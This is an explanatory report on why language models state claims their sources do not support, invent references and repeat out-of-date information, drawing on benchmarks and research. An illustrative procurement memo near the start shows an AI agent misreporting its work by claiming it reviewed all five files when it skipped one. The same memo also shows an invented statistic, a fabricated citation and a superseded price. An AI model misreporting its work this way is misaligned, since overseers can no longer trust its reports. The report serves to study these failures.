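# Source grounding failures in AI-assisted work: unsupported claims, invented references and out-of-date information

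## What does it mean for a claim to be grounded in a source?

A claim is grounded when an identified document, record or observation supports it. A source supports a claim when a reader who accepts the source would have to accept the claim as worded. Footnotes and laboratory notebooks exist so that a second person can check this support. AI systems now write, summarise and review a great deal of text, and some of their sentences look grounded but are not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, lists fabricated information among the failures of current systems and reports that almost a billion people use such systems in their daily lives.

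### Language models, agents and their records

A language model is a program that continues text by calculating how probable each possible next word (or fragment of a word) is, given the words so far. The software around it picks a likely candidate, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside its network, which developers adjust by training the model on very large collections of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes the first stage of training as learning to predict the next word in text that isn't labelled true or false. A model's training knowledge is whatever it learns this way and can state without consulting a document. When a model answers from training knowledge, a user cannot inspect the weights to find the passage that a statement came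 from.

When someone pastes a contract into the chat, or the software runs a web search and inserts the results, the model calculates its next word from this added text as well as from its weights. Engineers call everything the model is given at that moment the context. The reader now has a source to open, but nothing in the mechanism confines the answer to it. Words from the contract and words from training knowledge appear in the same prose, with no mark to tell them apart. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) test these routes separately in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, using questions that require an answer from memory, the use of a search tool, or an answer that stays within a supplied document. They note that a model that summarises a document well may struggle to answer from memory, and vice versa.

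An agent is a language model that works in steps and can call tools, such as a search engine or a file reader. To call a tool, the model writes a short structured request. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to write its next step. In a September 2025 engineering post, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that an agent running in this loop keeps generating more data that could matter for the next step, so developers have to manage what the context holds.

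An agent's transcript records its tool calls, their results and its messages. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. If a flight-booking agent ends by saying that it has booked the flight, that message is a claim that needs a source like any other. The airline's database shows whether the reservation exists.

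Many agents also save notes outside the model and read them back in later work. These notes accumulate different versions of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) describes an agent that stored the sentence "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later a second sentence that put the cyclist at TotalEnergies. If someone then asks which team Sagan rides for now, a search by similarity of wording may return the old note, because both notes name him and match the question about equally well. The old note is stale, meaning that it was true when the agent recorded it but something newer has since replaced it.

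### Support and truth

A source can support a false claim or fail to support a true one. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, uses a one-line document that says the most recent Summer Olympics took place in 2024, on Mars. Four sentences can be sorted by whether this document supports them and whether they are true.

| | Supported by the document | Not supported by the document |
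|---|---|---|
| **True** | The most recent Summer Olympics took place in 2024. | The 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Paris. |
| **False** | The 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. | The 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town. |

The Mars sentence is grounded but false, and the error comes from the document. The Paris sentence is true, but the document contradicts it, so a reader who has only this document cannot confirm it.

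More often, the document neither supports nor contradicts the claim. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a news article about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, and a machine-written summary of it. The summary dates the election to 2016, which is correct, and names the candidate as Zac Goldwin, though no Conservative MP of that name exists. Neither "2016" nor "Goldwin" appears in the article, so a reader needs another source to learn that the year is right and the name is wrong.

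A summary can include additions that are true but not supported by its source. Maynez and colleagues defend such additions when they improve the summary and agree with background knowledge, and the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also accepts that they could improve a summary. That seems reasonable for a sports report, where a little background helps, but it is a poor rule for a document that somebody will use to decide how to spend money, because the reader has to redo the research before relying on the sentence.

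### Hallucination, faithfulness, factuality and attribution

Researchers have several names for these relations and do not agree on them. "Hallucination" is the loosest term. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text. Maynez and colleagues applied it to any part of a summary that the input document does not support. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it garbles material from the document and extrinsic if it adds material from elsewhere. Paraphrases and sound inferences count as neither. Later, as models answered more questions without any document, people increasingly used the word to mean simply a false statement. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

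*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) divides hallucinations into two kinds. A faithfulness error departs from the prompt or the supplied text, while a factuality error contradicts what people know about the world. In the Olympics table, the columns concern faithfulness and the rows concern factuality. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) blurs this distinction by counting an answer as accurate if it is fully grounded in the document provided. By that rule, "on Mars" is an accurate answer.

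Bang and colleagues distinguish strictly between hallucination and factuality. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the input or the training data, whether or not it is true. Their example is a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the Paris games the answer is wrong, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not call it a hallucination, though OpenAI's definition would. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) sides with Bang and colleagues, arguing that factuality, unlike hallucination, needs an outside authority. Their definition is hard to apply in practice because readers can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues themselves build test questions from Wikipedia on the assumption that most advanced models were trained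 on it.

Liu and colleagues try to reconcile these views by asking evaluators to state which reference determines what is true, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, when asked where he lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries may call that a hallucination, while one who works on general questions may not. Stating whether the reference is the passage or the real world resolves the disagreement. But the definition counts only claims that are false according to the chosen reference, and classes claims that the reference cannot decide as unknown. A model can therefore add a claim that the document neither supports nor contradicts, and the definition would not count it as a hallucination even though it is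 ungrounded.

Attribution is the research term closest to grounding, and it has an exact definition. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, call a sentence Attributable to Identified Sources if it meets four conditions. The system must supply particular parts P of some body of sources along with the sentence. The sentence must be interpretable in its context. Its meaning, written out in full, must be a declarative statement s that can stand alone once the time of speaking is known. Finally, an ordinary hearer must be willing to affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

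Their example is a chatbot's remark that "he was 25 years old", which can be checked only because the conversation shows that it means "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". An encyclopedia paragraph that gives his birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the statement, even though it never states his age. Support can therefore require a little arithmetic, and it can also require shared knowledge. Adding the running times of three films to get the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy requires knowing which films make up the trilogy. Whether a source supports a claim can also depend on when the claim is made. A source that dates Harrison's death to November 2001 supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" today but would not have supported it in 2010.

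Human raters first see the sentence without its source and decide whether they understand it, because people who can see the source tend to fill in what a vague sentence leaves out. They then see the source and judge whether it supports all of the information in the sentence. The whole output fails if one detail is unsupported, if the wording is misleading, or if important context is lost. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not ask raters whether the statement is true or whether the source is trustworthy, and leave the quality of sources to separate measures.

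### A procurement memo with six faults

In an invented case, a group of clinics with 400 staff is thinking of buying Tarnbrook Rota, a program for scheduling shifts. The purchasing manager gives an AI agent five files and asks for a memo. The files are the supplier's brochure, this year's contract, a price list headed "Prices from January 2025", a report on a six-week trial at two clinics, and the notes of a staff meeting about the trial. The memo contains these sentences.

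| | Sentence in the memo | Failure | What a reader would have to look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "More than 300 clinics already use Tarnbrook Rota." | Invented fact | All five files, none of which gives a number of customers |
| 2 | "A 2024 article by Hallam and Oduya in the *Journal of Clinic Rostering* found that automated rotas reduce missed shifts." | Invented reference | A library catalogue, which has neither the article nor the journal |
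| 3 | "Under page 4 of the contract, the supplier must respond to urgent faults within one hour." | Unsupported citation | Page 4, which lists telephone hours and sets no response time |
| 4 | "The product cuts the time managers spend on rotas by 40 per cent." | Self-reported claim stated as fact | The brochure, the only file with the figure, and the trial report, which did not measure it |
| 5 | "A subscription costs £9 per user per month." | Superseded price | The dates on the price list and the contract, which sets £11.50 |
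| 6 | "I reviewed all five files." | Overclaim | The transcript, which has no call that opens the meeting notes |

Readers can't detect these problems from the wording alone. The figure of 300 clinics would be ungrounded even if the supplier turned out to have 300 customers, because the agent had no source for it. The article by Hallam and Oduya does not exist, so a reader who looks for it will not find it. The citation to page 4 of the contract is harder to catch because the page exists and deals with customer support. A reader who checks only that the page exists will miss that it does not support the claim.

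The 40 per cent figure does have the support it needs to pass the attribution test, but that support is not enough here. It would be correct to write "According to the brochure, the product cuts the time managers spend on rotas by 40 per cent." The memo leaves out "according to the brochure", so readers don't learn that the figure comes from the seller and that nobody independent has checked it.

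The £9 price also has a source, the January 2025 list, and only the contract beside it shows that the figure is out of date. In Murshed's terms for memory searches, this is a stale answer, meaning the right fact with an old value, whereas the price of another product would have been a miss. For 400 users, the difference in price comes to £12,000 a year.

The source for the claim that the agent reviewed all five files is the transcript, because the files themselves can't show whether the agent opened them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as asserting, in a final response, an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent or the quality of the rest of its work. An agent that opens four files out of five and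 says so has not overclaimed. Smyth and colleagues count a file as touched if any command returned to the agent at least one line found in no other file, but seeing the file's name in a directory listing is not enough. The agent that wrote the memo didn't meet even this low standard for the notes, which it never opened and which record a complaint from the head of payroll that the clinics' payroll software could not read the program's exports.

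## Why do language models state things their sources do not say?

The agent in the procurement case wrote "more than 300 clinics" although none of its five files gave a number of customers. Models also invent details when they have no files. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

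### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues start their explanation with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word. False statements in the training text cause some errors. But in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version of their 2025 paper, they prove that a well-fitted model will still produce falsehoods even if the training text contains no errors.

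The proof compares writing a valid statement with recognising one. Imagine an exam in which half the items come from the training text and the other half come at random from a set of |E| plausible falsehoods. Any language model can sit this exam, because it assigns a probability to every text. An item counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as "error" otherwise. The result is:

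err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of errors in what the model writes, err_iiv is the share of exam items that it misclassifies (the letters stand for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between two shares: how much of the model's output, and how much of the training text, consists of statements to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, while a gap remains, scaling those probabilities up or down would fit the training text better.

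The factor of two comes from the two ways the model can get an exam question wrong. First, it can accept a falsehood as valid. Each such falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the exam, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Second, it can mark a true statement as an error because it gives that statement too little probability. If δ is small, the missing probability must go to other low-probability texts, and nearly all of those are false when falsehoods far outnumber truths.

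Birthdays are a good example, with 364 wrong dates for each right one. If a birthday is absent from the training text, a model can't work it out from patterns. Its judgement of whether a given date is right is then close to a coin toss, and the lower bound on its error rate when stating such birthdays is close to 100 per cent. Models seldom misspell, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text.

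Kalai and his co-authors estimate how many such facts there are from the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. As a rough rule, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The full theorem, which holds with 99 per cent probability, lowers that bound by subtracting δ, 2/364, where 364 is the number of possible wrong dates, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for a training set of N examples. With δ at zero, the bound is about 18 per cent for 100 million examples but below 8 per cent for one million, so the rough rule is accurate only for large training sets.

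Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because models process text in fragments such as "EEP" rather than in letters. A version that spells the word out step by step counted correctly. The theory also fits some cases badly. Publications tend to appear many times, on web pages and in other papers' reference lists, so the singleton rule predicts few invented references, yet models have produced plenty of them. Kalai and colleagues suggest this is because a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. They also report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relation between singletons, calibration and errors.

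This result concerns truth more than grounding. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, from which the singleton result was developed, treats statements as true only if the source of the training documents contains them. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. The later version does not specify which responses to a prompt count as errors, so an unsupported sentence about a contract could count as one. But the birthday bound does not apply to contracts, because a document in the prompt may supply the fact that the training text lacked.

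### Grading that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and avoid falsehoods, which should teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and his co-authors argue in a 2025 paper that the usual tests work against this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. An answer with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Over a hundred such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 20 points and makes about 80 false statements. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may still rank an honest non-answer below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

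The proposed remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state this penalty in the question. "I don't know" still scores zero. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
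|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. The formula gives 3, and the 2026 article has the correct figure.)

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0 per cent, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answered 76.8 per cent wrongly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8 per cent, because GPT-5-mini declined most of the rest. Subtracting one point for each error puts GPT-5-mini ahead, at about −5 points per hundred questions against −56. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate, at 21.8 per cent against 20.2.

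Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who watches the leaderboard would drop it. With the scoring rule in the prompt, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question. Telling the models the penalty for an error was therefore not enough to stop them from guessing. The experiment did not test whether training under the new scoring would do better.

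*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that the grading argument assumes a model chooses whether to answer. According to the paper, a model makes no such choice. It only generates text, and what OpenAI calls guessing is all it can do. This may be right about how models work, but the grading argument does not require a choice. Training can make the text "I don't know" more or less probable, and GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2 per cent of the SimpleQA questions.

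Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the grading account alongside a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with a computable standard of truth on all inputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, which grading then amplifies. OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. Its example is a program with a calculator and a fixed table of answers that responds "I don't know" to everything else, though such a program would be useless for writing a memo. The two positions are compatible, because Xu and colleagues count failures to match the truth, and this program fails to match it on most inputs even though it states nothing false.

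### Errors about things the model knows

Missing knowledge cannot explain all of these errors, because models also get facts wrong that they can state when asked directly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that rules one of them out. One example describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and gives Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the possible answers. A model may answer Einstein because text about relativity names him so often that the association outweighs the "not". Across 2,925 questions, error rates for eight model configurations ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent. Models still made many errors when they had correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts.

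Their second test contains 500 everyday choices, built from common word associations so that one option is tempting but breaks a practical constraint in the prompt. They illustrate this kind of error by asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because short distances are usually associated with walking, even though the car has to get there. The Claude model in the test chose wrongly in 16.2 per cent of cases, the GPT model in 8.8, the Gemini model in 3.6 and the DeepSeek model in 36.4. In these errors, the model follows the more common association even though the prompt contains the information that settles the answer.

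Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem that the more frequent association wins. The theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidates, which weakens it by ruling out most of what could outweigh frequency. The behavioural results do not depend on the theorem. Training knowledge has a similar influence when a supplied document contradicts it, which matters most for out-of-date information.

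### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

Research on the internal workings of a model gives some idea of how it declines to answer and how this fails. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. The paper describes these steps in terms of features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a familiar name. Features can strengthen or inhibit one another.

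This model declines to answer by default. A circuit that marks the subject of a question as unfamiliar stays active unless features for known entities inhibit it. The name "Michael Jordan" activates these features, which weakens the refusal, and the model answers. This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact requested. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* also describes known-entity circuits that override the refusal, sometimes incorrectly.

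This fits the statistical account well. A person's name can occur in thousands of documents and their birthday in one or none, so the model may recognize the name, which suppresses declining, without having learned the date. This connection is an inference, though, and the circuit is not a reliable measure of what the model knows. In a later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, asking the model to play a child raised the activity of an "I don't know" feature on a question it could otherwise answer. A feature related to the difficulty of a problem also affected the "unknown answer" features.

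### Why a supplied document does not prevent it

A document helps only if it contains the answer and the model bases its next words on it. The most common problem is that the answer is missing. Purchasing memos usually mention how many customers a supplier has, so a model writing one is far more likely to follow "Tarnbrook Rota is already in use at" with a number than with an admission that the files give none. It then draws on its training to produce a plausible number. Grading adds to the problem because, as OpenAI notes, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive.

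A question can also lead a model to make an unsupported claim by assuming something the source does not say. "Which clause sets the one-hour response time?" presupposes that such a clause exists, and an answer that names a clause fits the question better than one that disputes the assumption. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes how training on human feedback inclines models to agree with users and avoid contradicting them, which would strengthen the effect.

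*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* measured something similar, but without giving the models a source document. It gave 57 models 200 invented names of bacteria and asked how much is known about each species. The prompt explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species, but 33.6 per cent of the 11,399 replies assigned a level of knowledge to a species that does not exist. Rates for single models ranged from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 92 per cent for a small Llama model. GPT-5-nano was correct slightly more often than the larger GPT-5 (99.5 against 97.5 per cent), so knowing more biology was evidently not the most important factor.

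A model can also misstate a long source by using only part of it. A contract may promise a response time on one page and exclude weekends forty pages later, so a correct answer needs both passages. If the model uses only the first, its answer has a real source but still misstates the contract. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) says that language models can give false information, particularly when their inputs are complex.

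Compression can also produce unsupported claims. A summary has to leave something out, and qualifiers are the easiest words to remove because the sentence stays grammatical without them. Suppose the Tarnbrook trial report says, "Missed shifts fell at one of the two clinics, which had also hired two nurses that month." Shortening this to "Missed shifts fell at one of the two clinics" leaves out the hiring, which is another possible explanation for the fall. Shortening it further to "Missed shifts fell during the trial" also leaves out the second clinic. The model invents no fact at either step, but the cuts strengthen the claim until the report no longer supports it. Both versions would fail the attribution test of Rashkin and colleagues, which rejects an output that loses important context.

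### How often it happens with a document supplied

FACTS Grounding tests long answers that must be based on a supplied document. The input can be up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) long, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*. Other language models judge the answers. According to the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, they first check whether an answer addresses the request and then whether the document fully supports it. The score is the share of answers that pass.

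Cheng and colleagues published scores for the second version in December 2025, covering fifteen models from that year. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 74.2 per cent, so even the best model failed on about a quarter of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed at 69.9, GPT-5 at 69.6 and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1, GPT-5.1 scored 50.0, and o4-mini came last with 29.3. Newer models did not reliably do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answered from memory but 5 points lower on supplied documents, a gap larger than the margins of error. These figures therefore don't support the assumption that a better-informed model will also stay closer to the documents it is given.

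Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, runs a leaderboard that scores models' summaries of articles. It keeps the articles private and introduced a harder set to test models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to DEV.co, that set has more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, Vectara's own checking model scores the summaries, and the latest update was in May 2026. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a second Vectara method, FaithJudge, which gives a judge model examples of errors that people have marked in other models' responses to the same articles. The judge model's verdicts agree with human ones notably better than earlier automated checks do. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists error rates from 6.26 to 20.74 per cent for twelve models, the older ones dating from 2024.

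Three models appear in both sets of results.

| Model | FACTS Grounding v2, answers that failed | FaithJudge, hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 6.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.1% | 6.26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4% | 11.94% |

The gap is about fourfold or more, and much of it probably reflects differences in what each test counts. FACTS Grounding fails a whole answer for one unsupported detail, and long answers contain more details. If each claim had a 98 per cent chance of being supported, independently of the others, a summary with five claims would be free of errors 90 per cent of the time and an answer with twenty claims only 67 per cent of the time. The same model would therefore fail about three times as often on the longer answers. FACTS Grounding also fails an answer that does not address the request, whereas Vectara's leaderboard reports the answer rate separately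 from the hallucination rate. A model that declines to summarise difficult articles may therefore score well on Vectara's hallucination rate and badly on FACTS Grounding.

Scores also depend on the judges. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8 per cent on the first version of FACTS Grounding, according to LLM Stats, which lists this as Google's own unverified figure. The released model scored 74.2 on the second version, which has improved judges. Some of the 13.6-point difference may come from changes between the preview and the release, but changing the judges can evidently move a score by more than the gap between most neighbouring models in the ranking. The owners of these tests also have an interest in the results. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* advises caution about rankings that include the test owner's own models, and three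 of the four best grounding scores belong to Google's models. The private questions and published method offer some protection, but replication by researchers without ties to an AI company would offer more.

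## How do models invent references, and how many reach published papers?

A reference to a research paper lists the authors, title, journal or conference, year and often a DOI (a permanent identifier that publishers register for a work) in a rigid format. Models learn this format very well because their training text contains so many reference lists. But details such as an article's first page or the name of its third author can't be inferred from the rest of the reference. If a model has not stored such a detail, it can only produce something plausible. This is why the procurement memo's reference to an article by Hallam and Oduya looks like any other.

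Models can invent references even when the user starts from real ones. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary in the journal PNAS whose two authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs into formatted references. A PubMed ID is a paper's serial number in a US government index of medical research, and the only way to tell which paper it belongs to is to look it up. Most of the commentary's dozen or so references do not appear in public databases, and PNAS has since retracted the commentary.

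### Which parts of a reference go wrong

An invented reference names a work that does not exist. Models also cite real works with wrong details, and counting the two together can be misleading. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, scored each part of a reference separately. They asked nine openly available models, without search access, for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles. The models produced about 108,000 references, or 12,000 each. A program looked up each reference in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research works, and a model with web search re-examined the doubtful cases. Two experts agreed with the verdicts on 93 per cent of a sample of 200.

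Every model was least accurate on authors' names. When asked for 15 references at a time, the models got the authors right in 3.4 to 13.3 per cent of cases and the title right in 10.9 to 40.2 per cent. Between 0.4 and 8.0 per cent of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in an answer and fell sharply after that, while citation style made almost no difference. These are fairly small models, and the best of them, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, dates from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current commercial systems. The order of difficulty is more informative, because an author list contains several names and so offers more chances for error than a year does.

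Chen and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct whether a given part of a reference was wrong. Within one field, such as titles, a probe ranked an incorrect entry as more likely to be wrong than a correct one 81 to 92 per cent of the time. When they applied a probe to a different field, this fell to between 46 and 59 per cent, close to chance. The internal signal for a wrong author list is therefore almost no help in detecting a wrong title. This may be why a real title so often appears with the wrong authors.

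They also found small groups of neurons (single computing units in the network) linked to errors in each field, from 30 for DOIs to 224 for titles, out of nearly 1.8 million. Amplifying the title group fourfold cut the share of correct titles from 76.3 to 4.7 per cent, which is good evidence that these neurons can cause errors. The evidence that switching them off reduces errors is weaker. Correct titles rose to 82.8 per cent and correct author lists from 17.5 to 23.7 per cent, but correct years fell from 48.5 to 46.5 per cent and correct venues (the journal or conference) from 41.2 to 35.1 per cent. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes an improvement across fields. Each condition used about 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references.

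### How often models invent whole works

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercially available models, again without search, for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedical research and AI. The models produced 69,557 references. A program compared each one with three databases and gave the best match a score out of 100, with up to 60 points for shared words in the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser's headline rates count every reference that scored below 80 as hallucinated.

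That threshold classifies many real papers as hallucinated. If a title has twelve different words and the model leaves out a six-word subtitle, the reference gets 30 points for the title and 40 for the correct authors and year. Its total of 70 is too low to pass, yet a reference with an exact title, the right year and entirely wrong authors passes with 80. Naser had a model with web search check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and 71 of them turned out to be real. The rates at a threshold of 65 are therefore a better estimate of how often the models invented a work.

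| Model | Scored below 80 | Scored below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

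Across all ten models, lowering the threshold from 80 to 65 reduces the rate from 41.7 to 17.4 per cent. Only about 2.5 per cent of the references scored below 30, meaning they resembled no indexed publication. The references in between are hard to classify. Naser interprets scores from 50 to 64 as signs of corrupted real titles, but papers on the same subject share so much vocabulary that a wholly invented title could also score in that range.

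Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's small model improved from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini at both thresholds, while Anthropic's became worse from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5. At the strict threshold, the models failed on 26.6 per cent of references in AI and 50.1 per cent in structural engineering, whose journals mostly require subscriptions and leave fewer traces online. Requests for "recent and influential" work failed 74.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.0 per cent for "seminal and foundational" work, and the difference had the same direction for every model. Recent papers have had less time to accumulate mentions in the training text, or appeared after the training cutoff. Both rates exceed the overall 41.7 per cent, so they evidently come from only part of the prompts.

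Unlike real references, invented ones also mostly do not recur when someone repeats a request. References that a model gave in only one of three attempts matched a database record 28.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for those it gave at least twice. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

Naser asked the same questions without requesting references and found no formal citations in 3,030 answers. He concludes that asking for citations causes models to invent them. The program that searched those answers used stricter criteria than elsewhere, so it may have missed some. *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026) reports a counterexample in which Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal and it added an invented reference. Topaz knew about hallucinations and checked the references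 but missed the invented one, which the journal's editor noticed. Text that already contains references may be enough to prompt a chatbot to add another.

Topaz's research group has since tested models too. The group found that 26 models invented 55 per cent of the medical references they were asked for, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), which reprints a Columbia press release. The group's preprint, from September 2026, has not yet been peer reviewed. The 55 per cent rate is more than twice the highest in the right-hand column above. The choice of models, topics and matching rules can evidently change the result this much, so there is no single rate at which models invent references.

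### What search and a database lookup change

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which could search the web, on 931 real papers. Each request gave a paper's title and first author and asked for an entry in BibTeX, a plain-text format that reference software can read. The models only had to describe a given paper correctly, not think of a suitable one.

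Models with access to search rarely invented details. Of all the fields scored, 83.6 per cent were correct, 10.1 per cent were missing, 3.5 per cent were partly correct, 1.8 per cent were made up and 1.0 per cent came from another paper or from the wrong version of the same one. But each entry has up to nine fields, and only 50.9 per cent of entries were correct throughout. Of the 1,372 faulty entries, about two thirds had just one or two wrong fields, and only 14 described a different paper entirely.

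The main measure also checked authors loosely, comparing only the first author's surname, and 90.7 per cent of author fields passed. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, the figure fell to 79.6 per cent, mostly because models left out co-authors or formatted names differently.

Search did not make up for what the models had not learned in training. The models got 92.7 per cent of bibliographic fields right for highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, 82.0 per cent for rarely cited papers and 65.0 per cent for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2 per cent for the highly cited papers to 41.4 per cent for the recent ones. The models ran a search for more than 97 per cent of the recent papers, so the problem was how they used the results. Gemini 3 Flash still got 83.4 per cent of fields right for these papers, while GPT-5 got 56.9 per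 cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 54.7 per cent. The companies' interfaces don't show whether a model copied a detail from a page it found or filled it in from training.

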